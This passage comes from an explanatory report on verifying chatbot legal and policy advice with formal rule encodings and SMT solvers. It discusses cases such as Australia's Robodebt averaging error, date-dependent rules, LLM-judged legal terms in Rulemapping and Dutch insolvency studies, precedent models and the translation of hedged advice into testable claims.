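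Similarly, one LLM-written program in Bae's study had no access to the transitional provision but applied the ordinary grace period to the same companies. At least on the reading that Bae prefers, its results matched the provision's until the 2017 reports and differed afterwards, so a test that ended in 2017 would not have revealed the difference.

A match therefore supports a reading to the extent that rival readings would have failed the same test. Cases where the readings agree add no support, however many there are. A match is also weaker evidence if the encoder adjusted the rules using the same records. Coppola corrected three details after comparing names with the official result, including one where the law refers to "all the lists" but officials count only those that qualified for seats. These corrections affected all three readings equally, so they could not favour reading C. Bae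 chose the start of the grace period to fit the companies' statements, then checked that choice on companies that had been held back.

Even if reading C were the only one that matched the officials' decisions, that would only show what officials did. Legal arguments are needed to show that C is the correct reading. For example, a reading that leaves seats empty, or that lets an arbitrary order decide who enters parliament, fits badly with the constitution.

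### When the official decisions are wrong

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the official decisions themselves were unlawful. The scheme compared people's reported income with tax records to find those who had been overpaid social security. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual figures. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* explains that the system derived fortnightly income from the annual amount.

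Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would assume that she had earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits and demand some of the money back. An encoder could write the averaging step like this:

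`(= fortnightlyIncome (/ annualIncome 26))`

A solver given this formula would return "valid" for the claim that she owes money. Testing the formula against the scheme's own decisions would not reveal the error, because officials had made those decisions in the same way.

*Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that the court found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* says the court declared, with some qualifications, that debts based solely on averaged tax data were invalid.

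A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that the government open the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. It also found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law's rules on income. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

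A few hand-written cases could have exposed the error. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who advised the inquiry explains that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging gives the right answer for full-time employees with constant pay, so a test set containing only such people would have missed the error. Testing the student's case above would have revealed it, if somebody had worked out her entitlement from the law and her payslips.

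Better data alone would not have made the calculations lawful. Australia's welfare department also used income apportionment, a method that started from people's own payslips but still spread their earnings beyond the period the law allowed. The department stopped using it in 2020, and the national ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025).

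### Which version applies on which date

Robodebt covered payments from as far back as 2010–11, so anyone checking a decision about those payments would have needed the rules for that year. Bae shows that looking up the text in force on the date in question can fail, using the Korean rules and two smaller studies, one of US income tax and one of the minimum number of procedures that German hospitals must perform.

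| Rule | How the date matters | Mistake from using only the text in force on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Korean SME status, 2015 to 2018 | Some companies keep their old status for a fixed time | Applies the new ceilings to companies that the law protected |
| Korean revenue ceilings raised in 2025 | Facts from the previous period fix a company's status for a year | Applies the new ceilings too early |
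| US tax amounts | The government publishes them in the autumn before the tax year they govern | Uses next year's amounts for this year's tax |
| German hospital minimums | The current text lists a value for each year | None, if the encoder reads the whole text |

Using the previous year's amounts changed the tax by at least 1% on half of Bae's 2,000 invented US returns.

The encoder can deal with these cases by making the date part of the vocabulary. The Korean transitional provision could look like this, with dates written as numbers:

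```
(=> (and wasSmeUnderOldRules
         (>= decisionDate 20150101)
         (<= decisionDate 20180331))
    isSme)
```

The rule that denies SME status to companies above the new ceilings then needs an exception for the same companies and dates, or the two rules would contradict each other. The description of `decisionDate` also has to specify which date it means, since a company files its annual report the year after the one it covers. If a user gives no date, the LLM that translates the advice should leave `decisionDate` empty instead of assuming today's date. The solver can then return "satisfiable", with scenarios showing that the answer depends on the date.

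### Outdated rules and confident verdicts

On 1 March 2026, France delayed the increase in family benefits that used to begin when a child turned 14, as The Connexion's *French family benefits drop* reports. Suppose a mother of three asks a chatbot about a child who turns 14 in April 2026, and it tells her that her payments will go up. A checker that still uses the old rules would return "valid", because the solver does not check whether the rules are still law. The confidence score could also be at its maximum, because it concerns only the translation.

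Overall test scores may not reveal the problem either. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to the years 2015 to 2023, 3.5% of the decisions on company size changed, but agreement with the companies' statements rose slightly, from 85.3% to 85.8%, even though the ceilings were wrong for those years.

A more direct safeguard is to store a start date, an end date and a legal source with every rule. IPP's *Social benefits*, a set of tables for a French tax and benefits model, records these for amounts and conditions, some of which go back to 1932. The checker can then withhold a verdict when a case falls outside the period for which someone has confirmed the rules. Old versions need to stay available because people will keep asking about past payments.

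When a law changes, the encoder can use a solver to find cases that the old and new versions decide differently, as with two competing readings. For the French reform, the only differences should involve children in the age range that lost the increase, on or after the date the change applies to them. A difference for a six-year-old, or for a payment in 2025, would mean the update had broken something else. The encoder should also write cases by hand for the days just before and after the change, and have someone work out the right answers from the transitional provisions.

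## Supplying answers for terms that need judgment

Rules can be up to date and match every official decision, yet still contain predicates that nobody can compute. If an encoder keeps "reasonable steps" or "safe and secure" as a predicate, the question of whether it is true arises in each new case. A person or a language model can answer it, or earlier court decisions may already settle it. The system can also leave the predicate without a value and report which judgment is missing.

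### A rule with one judged condition

Suppose an airline promises compensation to passengers who arrive at least three hours late, provided that they claim within 60 days and the airline did not take reasonable steps to avoid the delay. The rule could look like this:

```
(= compensationDue
   (and (>= hoursLate 3)
        (<= daysUntilClaim 60)
        (not tookReasonableSteps)))
```

The `=` makes the rule work in both directions, so it also determines who gets no compensation. Suppose a passenger arrives four hours late and claims after 20 days, and a chatbot tells her that the airline owes her compensation. The solver can compute from those numbers that the first two conditions hold, so she gets compensation exactly when `tookReasonableSteps` is false. If whoever judges that is right 85% of the time, the conclusion is also right only 85% of the time, even though the solver computes the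 other two conditions exactly.

The judgment makes no difference for someone who arrived only two hours late, because she gets nothing either way. Such cases can make a system look more reliable than it is. If 60% of claimants fail one of the computed conditions and the system handles all of them correctly, but it is right for only 85% of the others, whose claims depend on the judgment, its overall accuracy is 94%.

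Running the solver before anyone has judged the open terms shows which cases need judgment. If the verdict is already "valid" or "invalid", nobody needs to judge. For the passenger who arrived four hours late, the verdict is "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the airline took reasonable steps and one in which it did not, so someone has to judge which is true. The meaning of a later "valid" verdict depends on where that missing value comes from.

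| Source of the value | What "valid" then means |
|---|---|
| A person | Compensation follows from the rules, the facts and that person's finding |
| A language model | It follows from the rules, the facts and the model's answer, whose error rate someone has to measure |
| Precedents | It follows from the rules, the facts and earlier decisions, if someone has described those decisions correctly |
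| None | The solver cannot return "valid" for this passenger, and the report names the missing judgment |

As with a disputed reading, the LLM that translates the advice should not supply the value. Otherwise the chatbot's remark that the airline could easily have used a spare aircraft might become a premise.

### Asking a person or leaving the value open

When a person supplies the value, the report can name the claims officer or inspector and give their reasons, so the passenger knows whose decision to challenge. But people are slow, and they disagree. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) used a dataset of 1,000 German social media posts that two paid annotators had labelled for incitement to hatred. Despite extensive guidelines, the annotators disagreed on 132 of them.

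Leaving the value open preserves the solver's guarantee. Like the British Nationality Act program, the chatbot could tell the passenger that she will get compensation unless the airline took reasonable steps. This statement follows from the rule and her facts, so the solver would return "valid" without anyone judging whether the steps were reasonable. That may be enough for a passenger deciding whether to file a claim. An office with thousands of claims has to decide each one, so researchers have tried having language models judge such conditions.

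### Language models inside a fixed structure

Rulemapping is a commercial method in which lawyers draw a statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions joined by "and" and "or". German courts, law firms and public agencies have used it for more than two decades. In May 2026, von Cossel, who is affiliated with the company behind it, published a test of a version in which a language model answers the questions at the ends of the branches. The test used section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. In simplified form, the first part of this provision looks like this:

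```
(and (or incitesHatred callsForViolentOrArbitraryMeasures)
     suitedToDisturbPublicPeace
     (or targetsProtectedGroup
         targetsSectionOfPopulation
         targetsIndividualMember))
```

For each question, an expert compiles a short guide from legal commentaries and court decisions. The LLM answers yes or no, and ordinary code combines the answers. The expert can choose to have some questions answered by calculation instead, such as whether a time limit has expired. Here all the questions were about the wording of a post, so the LLM answered them.

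One post in the dataset insults ethnic Germans as "potatoes" and calls for them to be wiped out. According to von Cossel's analysis, the post calls for violence and targets a protected group, but it is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because the majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. Because it fails this one requirement, the post is not an offence under this provision.

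A legal researcher who did not specialize in section 130 built the tree and the guides in about three hours, then spent another four or five hours refining them on about 50 other posts. For comparison, von Cossel gave the same models a long prompt and a short one. The long prompt contained the same legal material and instructions to work through the elements in order, but nothing forced the model's final answer to agree with its findings on each element. The short prompt contained only the question of whether the post was punishable under section 130(1). The table covers the 868 posts on which the annotators agreed.

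| Model | Rulemapping: illegal posts flagged | Rulemapping: flagged posts that were illegal | Long prompt: illegal posts flagged | Long prompt: flagged posts that were illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 89% | 86% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| GPT-o1 | 82% | 80% | 100% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91% | 48% | 93% | 37% |
| OSS 120B | 50% | 75% | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 73% | 100% | 29% |

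With the long prompt, most models flagged nearly every illegal post, but about two-thirds of the posts they flagged were legal. The short prompt gave similar results. Von Cossel thinks the models were confusing offensive posts with illegal ones. For example, most of the prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of the law covers. Asking about each element separately made this mistake less likely.

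Laypeople labelled the posts in this comparison, and leaving out the ones they disagreed about probably removed the hardest. A legal expert labelled 102 posts, nine of them as illegal. With GPT-4o, Rulemapping flagged 13 posts, of which five were legal, and missed one illegal post. The long prompt flagged all nine illegal posts but also 22 legal ones, so Rulemapping still did better overall. Some of its advantage may come from refining it on the practice posts, since von Cossel does not describe any similar refinement of the prompts.

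The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the tree. It flags a post as illegal only if the model answers "yes" on the attack, the threat to public peace and the target, so one wrong "no" clears an illegal post. If a model gets each of these three right 90% of the time for illegal posts, and its errors are independent, it will flag only 73% of them. GPT-5 mini flagged 14% of the illegal posts but still classified 92% of all posts correctly, because so few were illegal. Newer models may judge each element better than the old ones in this test, but their remaining errors will combine in the same way.

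### Clauses left in ordinary language

Errors on individual clauses don't always compound, because an "or" between clauses can hide them. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) had a small language model apply a policy on disruptive messages clause by clause, 100 times for each message. It got at least one clause wrong for most messages. But the policy covers attacks on groups defined by nationality, race, gender or several other traits, so if a message attacks a nationality, also wrongly marking "gender" as true doesn't change the result.

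When asked repeatedly about the same clause of the same message, the model was usually right every time or wrong every time, so taking a majority vote would have corrected few of its errors. Oh and colleagues suggest rewording the clauses that caused errors across many messages, including the one on gender.

The same work introduces Logitext, a language for documents that are only partly logical. An author marks the clauses that matter, gives each one a name and writes formulas connecting the names. The clauses themselves stay in ordinary language. Logitext can then search for a text that fits the document:

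1. An SMT solver chooses a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the formulas.
2. An LLM writes a text meant to fit that combination.
3. The LLM checks the text against each clause and rewrites it if any of them comes out wrong.
4. If no text fits after a set number of attempts, the solver tries another combination.

People who review encoded rules could use a solver to get an example of every combination that a policy allows or forbids. Language models are bad at listing these combinations unaided. On the content policies that Oh and colleagues tested, even GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations the solver could find.

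Classifying an existing text is simpler. The LLM judges the clauses and the solver combines the results, much as in Rulemapping. Oh and colleagues compared Logitext with a prompt containing a few worked examples, on ten tasks with 50 or 100 texts each. Logitext was more accurate on seven tasks, but its losses were larger than its gains, so its unweighted average accuracy was 62%, compared with 64% for the prompt. On one task, about companies' supply-chain disclosures, Logitext got 33% right and the prompt 72%.

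Oh and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to misjudged clauses. In some cases the model misjudged a clause but gave the right answer when it considered the whole text at once, which a fixed structure prevents. Some errors in an earlier round of tests occurred because an annotator had encoded a list of examples as a list of requirements.

Oh and colleagues describe language-model reasoning as a new "theory" for SMT solvers, like the existing ones for numbers and strings. When an ordinary solver returns "unsatisfiable", no example exists, and verification relies on this for every "valid" verdict. When Logitext searches for a text, however, it may return "unsatisfiable" because the LLM failed to write a suitable one in the attempts it had.

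### Judging terms with the help of earlier decisions

Besides giving the model an expert's guide to what a term generally means, researchers can show it how courts have applied the term. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) did this in *Machina Pauliana* for Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which lets the person managing a bankrupt estate undo transactions that harmed creditors. In one of their examples, a director sells himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and pays by deducting the price from a loan he says he made to the company. He thereby recovers everything he says the company owes him, at the other creditors' expense.

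Boven and colleagues encoded the rule in Catala with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Catala handles the dates and the logical structure, but it takes three open terms as inputs: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it caused "prejudice to creditors", and whether the parties knew or should have known that it would. The last term needs eight yes-or-no values, partly because the law presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy and lets the parties rebut it.

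To find relevant decisions, the researchers filtered more than 270,000 Dutch civil judgments down to 846 that mention Article 42 or the two articles on presumed knowledge. For each open term, a program looks for judgments in which a court ruled on that term and that resemble the new case. It also adds rulings by other courts in the same litigation, since a higher court may have overturned the first decision. An LLM reads these rulings with the facts of the new case, then returns the values and an explanation.

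The test used ten cases from outside this collection, mostly from a journal that publishes legally notable judgments. The first author annotated the correct values by hand. The table shows results with five retrieved judgments per term. Term scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most of the true "yes" values and adds few false ones.

| Model | Correct final verdicts | Voluntary | Prejudice | Knowledge |
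|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 6 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The models did very badly at judging what the parties knew. Of the knowledge items they marked as true, at most 16% were true according to the annotations. These errors did not always make the final verdict wrong, because a transaction that caused no prejudice stands whatever the parties knew.

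Scores were much the same with ten retrieved judgments as with none. Retrieval mainly gave the explanations citations that a lawyer could look up. One case concerned money that the debtor had passed on to a third party. GPT-5.5 cited a judgment that the court itself had called somewhat comparable, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini also cited another judgment for opposite conclusions. Gemini found prejudice because the payment left less for the creditors. GPT-5.5 found none because the payment corrected a bank's mistake, and the court agreed.

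In another case, all three models found that nobody had proved the debtor's knowledge. The court had treated it as established because the other side had not disputed it enough, but the models could not easily have inferred this from the facts they received. Mistral's explanation also placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. Catala compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption of knowledge, but the explanation still relied on that presumption, so it would have given a lawyer a false account of how the system reached its result.

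Ten difficult cases are too few to rank the models or to estimate how the system would do on routine ones. Boven and colleagues also did not test a language model deciding whole cases on its own, so their results do not show how much the Catala program helped.

### Precedent as an ordering of reasons

In the Dutch system, the language model decides what an earlier judgment implies for a new case. The philosopher John Horty, building on work by Grant Lamond, gives a precise account of when a precedent binds a court. On this account, a court that decides a case ranks the reasons present in it, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

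Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definitions. A case has a set of facts X, each favouring one side, an outcome s, and the reason R that the court gave for that outcome. R consists of one or more facts that favour the winner. The decision then ranks reason V above reason U under these conditions:

```
U < V   if   U ⊆ the facts in X that favour the loser
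        and  R ⊆ V, where V contains only facts that favour the winner
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is included in". A new decision is permissible if adding its rankings to the existing ones does not rank any two reasons each above the other. An outcome is required if no permissible decision reaches the opposite outcome.

In Mullins's example, an airline refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, which was on a leash or in a cage. A court held that this was not discrimination because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. That decision ranks the risk above the restraint. Later, another passenger wants to bring a dog that is restrained but also a risk. If the restraint is the only point in her favour, the court has to decide for the airline. If the dog is also an assistance animal, the court may decide for either side, because the crocodile case did not weigh that factor.

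*Closing the Loop* applies the account to a ban on vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. A motorized scooter that is just as fast must then count as a vehicle, while a child's tricycle must not, because nothing about it favors applying the ban. An ambulance involves a consideration that no court has weighed, so a court could decide either way.

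An encoder could use this to set `isVehicle` to true for the scooter and false for the tricycle, and leave it open for the ambulance. The solver would then return "satisfiable" for advice about the ambulance instead of relying on a guess. But someone still has to decide that the new scooter is fast enough to be dangerous, so part of the judgment is now made in describing the facts rather than in interpreting the word "vehicle".

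How much detail an encoder records about a precedent also affects which later decisions it constrains. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty imagine parents who respect each other's decisions about their children, Emma and Max. Emma folded her clothes but threw toys on the floor, and she was inattentive at school. Her mother finds that she behaved well at home and badly at school, and gives her ice cream because behavior at home matters more. Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher. He also behaved well at home and badly at school, so his father has to give him ice cream too. If the parents had recorded only that folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and being inattentive, his father could refuse.

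Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on AI and law, objects that such intermediate findings often come from researchers analysing cases, not from the law itself. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of the areas of law he discusses. An encoder should therefore record the findings a court made, without adding neater ones.

Courts can also avoid following a precedent by reading it more narrowly. Suppose the crocodile's flight lasted 14 hours, but the court mentioned only the safety risk. A later court considering a one-hour flight might say that the flight's length was essential to the original decision. Mullins shows that if courts may do this without limit, the reasons they give no longer bind anyone. A precedent would then govern only new cases at least as strong for the winning side as the original. He defends Horty's account by treating such reinterpretation as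 a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification. An encoder can't predict when a court will reinterpret a precedent, so a value inferred from one needs a date and a source, like any other legal rule.

### Certifying the steps of an argument

*Closing the Loop* mainly proposes using verified law as a training signal for language models, but it also describes two levels of guarantee. For a calculation such as a filing deadline, the system would certify that the result follows from the encoded rules. For terms that need judgment, it would certify only that the argument addresses every required step in the right order and that the logical links between the steps are valid.

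The paper's example is the US Congress's power to regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. The encoding lists five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether Congress made findings about its effects. For each factor, a language model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The checker rejects an analysis that leaves out a factor. It also enforces the paper's reading of the case law, on which the other factors cannot justify a law if the activity is not economic. It does not check whether the activity really is economic.

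Horty's account supports the paper's claim that the two levels may converge as courts decide more cases. For example, since the US Supreme Court ruled on growing marijuana for personal medical use, lower courts have had to treat that activity as economic. However, the paper's formal language encodes rules, not ranked reasons. Nobody has yet compared the proposed system with other legal AI.

One of the paper's examples also shows how a settled question can be reopened. A US appeals court had to decide whether a dredge, a machine that digs up the seabed, was a "vessel". It considered the question settled because it had earlier ruled that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the dredge was a vessel.

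In the compensation example, the stronger guarantee covers the length of the delay, the date of the claim and what follows from them once `tookReasonableSteps` has a value. To support that value, the airline could require an argument covering spare aircraft, replacement crew and other flights. The checker could reject an argument that omitted replacement crew, but it would accept one containing a false claim that no crew was available, unless someone checked that claim against the staffing records.

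## Turning advice into claims a solver can test

The claims so far have been tidy, such as "the airline owes her compensation". Chatbots usually mix a claim like that with forecasts, suggestions and comfort, and an LLM has to translate the mixture before the solver can test any of it. Suppose a passenger writes that her flight on Friday was six hours late and asks whether she can get her money back. The chatbot replies:

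> Your flight left six hours late, so you can get a refund if you didn't take it. It will probably arrive within a week. You should apply online, because our phone lines are busy. Don't worry, claiming a refund won't affect your return flight.

### Sentence by sentence

In this invented example, the airline has encoded three rules:

```
(=> (and (>= departureDelayHours 5) (not didTravel)) isRefundEligible)
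(=> isRefundEligible mayApplyOnline)
(=> isRefundEligible (= paymentDeadlineDays 7))
```

The last rule gives the airline seven days to pay after a passenger applies. The translation may use only the predicates and quantities that appear in these rules.

| Words in the answer | Closest translation | What happens to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Your flight left six hours late | `(= departureDelayHours 6)` | Kept, as a premise |
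| if you didn't take it | `(not didTravel)` | Kept, as a premise |
| you can get a refund | `isRefundEligible` | Kept, as the claim |
| It will probably arrive within a week | `(<= paymentDeadlineDays 7)` | A forecast becomes a deadline, and "probably" disappears |
| You should apply online | `mayApplyOnline` | A recommendation becomes a permission |
| because our phone lines are busy | None | Lost |
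| claiming a refund won't affect your return flight | None | Lost |
| Don't worry | None | Nothing to test |

The solver returns "valid" for the first sentence. The condition "if you didn't take it" becomes a premise even though the chatbot has no information about whether it is true. This does no harm, because a claim follows from the rules, the facts and a condition exactly when "if the condition holds, the claim holds" follows from the rules and facts alone. If the translation dropped the condition, the solver would return "satisfiable".

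The closest translations of the second and third sentences are also valid given the same premises. A system that used these translations would report three valid claims, although only the first means the same as the chatbot's sentence.

The encoder could fix one of the losses by adding a predicate and a rule to check the sentence about the return flight. Whether a refund affects that flight is a matter of policy, and some passengers would lose their trip home if the answer were wrong. No new predicate would help with "Don't worry", which is neither true nor false.

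Amazon's product can at least record such gaps. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation*, a technical reference page, lists separate fields for the parts of premises and claims that the system could not fully translate. An application could use these fields to show the passenger which sentences the system has not checked.

### Hedges

The solver tests whether a claim holds in every case that fits the rules and premises, but a claim with "probably" in it allows for exceptions. None of the operators AWS lists for rules (if-then, and, or, not, equality and comparisons of size) expresses likelihood. An encoder could add a number for the share of refunds that arrive within a week, but its value would have to come from payment records because a refund policy doesn't contain it.

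Leaving out the hedge changes the advice, because "It will arrive within a week" is a firmer promise than the chatbot made. The version with the deadline states when the airline must pay, which may differ from when the money arrives because airlines sometimes pay late.

A defeasible rule allows exceptions, as "usually" does, but it doesn't specify how often its conclusion is true. It determines which conclusion gives way when two conflict. For example, "passengers who did not travel get no refund" can be the general rule even if most people who apply fall under an exception.

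A solver can test some hedges about possibility. "You may be entitled to a refund" can mean that the rules and known facts don't exclude a refund. Read this way, the sentence is correct if the verdict on "you are entitled" is "valid" or "satisfiable", because either verdict means that `isRefundEligible` can be true together with the rules and premises. A system that translates the sentence as plain `isRefundEligible` will mark it "satisfiable" when the passenger hasn't mentioned whether she flew, and may then reject advice that was rightly cautious. People often take "you may be entitled" to mean more than that a refund isn't excluded, so a sentence can pass this test without being good advice.

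Another approach is to keep hedged claims away from the solver. In *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), an LLM sorts the claims in an answer into six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver. Common-sense, probabilistic and vague claims, including those containing "likely" or "possibly", go to a panel of LLM judges.

Singh and colleagues tested this sorting on six sets of reasoning questions with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its average accuracy was 74% with sorting, 68% when every claim went to the solver and 61% when none did. Sorting mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, where accuracy fell from 30.5% to 15.2% without it. One likely reason is that the solver rejects a sound common-sense step if nobody has written down the fact behind it.

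These are puzzles and exam questions with known answers, so the results do not show how well LLM judges assess a forecast about a refund. The scoring also lets an answer pass on the judges' support alone, without a single proved claim. A claim the solver proves gets 1.0, a claim the judges support gets 0.9, and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims don't contradict one another. Singh and colleagues warn that users may put too much confidence in a label like "verified" if they don't know which kind of check it refers to.

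### Recommendations and permissions

"You should apply online" could mean that the passenger must apply online, that she is allowed to, or that it would be wise. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues wrote for labelling contracts cover the first two meanings but have no entry for "should". They treat "shall" and "must" as obligations, "may" as a permission, and "shall not" and "may not" as prohibitions. If a company must disclose information, then it may disclose it, but the reverse does not follow.

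Under the airline's rules, `mayApplyOnline` is valid. A claim that she *must* apply online would need its own predicate, and the result would be "satisfiable" because the rules neither require nor exclude it.

The chatbot probably meant that applying online would be wise. That can't be determined from the policy, which covers what passengers may do, not what they want. To test the recommendation, somebody would have to specify the passenger's goal and compare her options. If the vocabulary included the waiting time for each method, the solver could check whether applying online is faster. Even if it is, "You should apply online" would follow only if we also assumed that she should choose the fastest method, which may be wrong for someone who finds the website hard to use.

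The same gap can hide a more costly mistake. Suppose the airline also offers delayed passengers a free seat on a later flight. The rules allow both options, so checking the advice against them cannot show that "take the refund" is bad advice for a passenger who still needs to travel and would have to buy an expensive new ticket.

### Pronouns, times, conditions and reasons

Translation sometimes loses meaning that the vocabulary could express. Bayless and colleagues report that translations can go wrong because of ambiguous pronouns, unstated limits of time or condition, and complicated nesting or negation.

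In the chatbot's answer, "it" means the flight in the first sentence and the refund in the second. The passenger also has two flights, but the vocabulary has only one `didTravel`. If she skipped the outbound flight and later took the return flight, the translation could contain both values of `didTravel`, and the solver would return "impossible" for an ordinary trip. A vocabulary for customers with several flights needs a separate item for each flight or a description specifying which flight the item is about.

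Descriptions also help clarify what times refer to. The passenger wrote that her flight was "six hours late", which could refer to departure or arrival, but the rule covers only departure. The week in "within a week" could start when she applies, when the airline accepts her claim or when she reads the answer. AWS says that descriptions of vocabulary items are the primary factor in translation accuracy, and that vague ones are the most common reason for ambiguous results.

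A condition stated in one sentence often applies to the next. The forecast about payment depends on the passenger qualifying for a refund, and therefore on "if you didn't take it" in the previous sentence. If the translation omits that condition, the verdict on the payment deadline drops from "valid" to "satisfiable", because no rule sets a deadline for an ineligible passenger.

Policies leave out conditions too. The airline policy that Bayless and colleagues encoded says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if departure is at least five hours late. Other parts of the policy specify that the passenger must not have travelled, but this sentence does not, so it is unclear whether someone who waited and flew could also get a refund. The invented rule above requires that the passenger did not fly, which settles the question in the airline's favour.

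Reasons are difficult to check because entailment does not test whether a reason is the right one. The first sentence gives the delay as a reason, and the translation keeps it as a premise. If the chatbot had instead written "you can get a refund because you are a frequent flyer", the delay and the missed flight would still entail the refund, and an extra premise about frequent flying would not change the verdict. The passenger might then wrongly expect a refund after a short delay next time. The list of rules behind the verdict could expose the mistake, since none of them mentions frequent flyers.

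### How many sentences yield a claim

In the example, only one of the four sentences translates without loss. That proportion can't be used to estimate the share for real chatbots, because the example was built to contain several kinds of loss. The studies closest to measuring that share measure other things instead.

Bayless and colleagues built a test set of 522 items, including 14 that a system should be unable to translate. Human annotators of an earlier dataset had marked these 14 questions as unanswerable from the text, so their number reflects how the researchers put the set together. Singh and colleagues tested their sorting step on 54 claims and deliberately included hard cases, among them idioms such as "gave 110%". The step sorted 94% of the claims correctly. Of the 32 claims that belonged with the LLM judges, it sent only one to the solver by mistake.

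Measuring the share would be fairly simple. Two people could split a few hundred real answers into statements and mark whether each has a faithful translation in a given vocabulary. They should also record which statements the customer would act on, because in the refund answer, the sentence about the return flight may matter more to her than the one about payment.

### What contracts leave unsaid

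Even a sentence with a clear translation may not follow from the text without further assumptions. The inferences that Wang and colleagues relabelled by strict entailment come from ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage with a possible conclusion and labels the conclusion entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means the passage neither entails nor contradicts it. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts.

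| Change of label | Examples |
|---|---|
| Entailed to neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted to neutral | 18 |
| Neutral to entailed | 14 |
| Neutral to contradicted | 4 |
| Between entailed and contradicted | 2 |

Of the 109 changes, 89 were to "neutral". The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its totals for the new labels add up to 500, so the share of labels that changed is 27% or 22%, depending on which figure is right.

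Some of the strict labels are debatable. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues labelled as neutral the conclusion that this may include information conveyed verbally, because it assumes that speech is a form of disclosure. Most readers would call that part of what "disclose" means. The annotators agreed 81% of the time (kappa = 0.63), and a logician settled the disputed labels. Both annotators had training in formal reasoning and written guidelines, so their disagreement suggests that even strict entailment leaves room for judgment about which assumptions a text already contains.

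In the study, five LLMs wrote formulas, and the labels came either from the solver or from a model told to run it. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simpler method in which each model chose labels directly from the text and guidelines.

| Model | Model reads the text | Model labels from its formulas | Solver labels from the formulas | No usable solver result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
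| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns of figures show how often the label was right by the strict standard. Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Claude was the only model for which using the solver scored higher than having the model read the text, even though strict labels should favour a solver. Much of the weaker models' trouble came from code that still didn't work after three rounds of repair.

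The types of error differed more than the scores. When the models read the text, they often labelled a neutral conclusion as entailed, which happened in 12% of examples for DeepSeek, 17% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen. With the solver, these figures fell to 1%, 8% and 13%. But the opposite error, labelling an entailed conclusion as neutral, rose from 10% to 22% for DeepSeek, from 7% to 18% for GPT-OSS and from 1% to 15% for Qwen. (The paper's breakdown of the solver's errors for Claude and Llama doesn't match their overall error rates.)

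Wang and colleagues conclude that models fill gaps with assumptions, while solvers expose the gaps by leaving conclusions open. This fits the results, but the text did entail some of the conclusions that the solver labelled neutral, even by the strict standard, so the formulas must have left something out. For example, a translation might use one predicate for "reveal" and another for "disclose" and never connect them.

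Using a solver does not keep out unsupported assumptions. In one example, a passage from an agreement requires each party to return materials on request. An LLM's translation added permissions and a clause about duties that continue after the agreement ends, neither of which was in the passage. The solver then treats these additions as terms of the agreement.

### Stating the missing premises

One response is to let an LLM supply assumptions but make it write each one down. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its system processes each step as follows.

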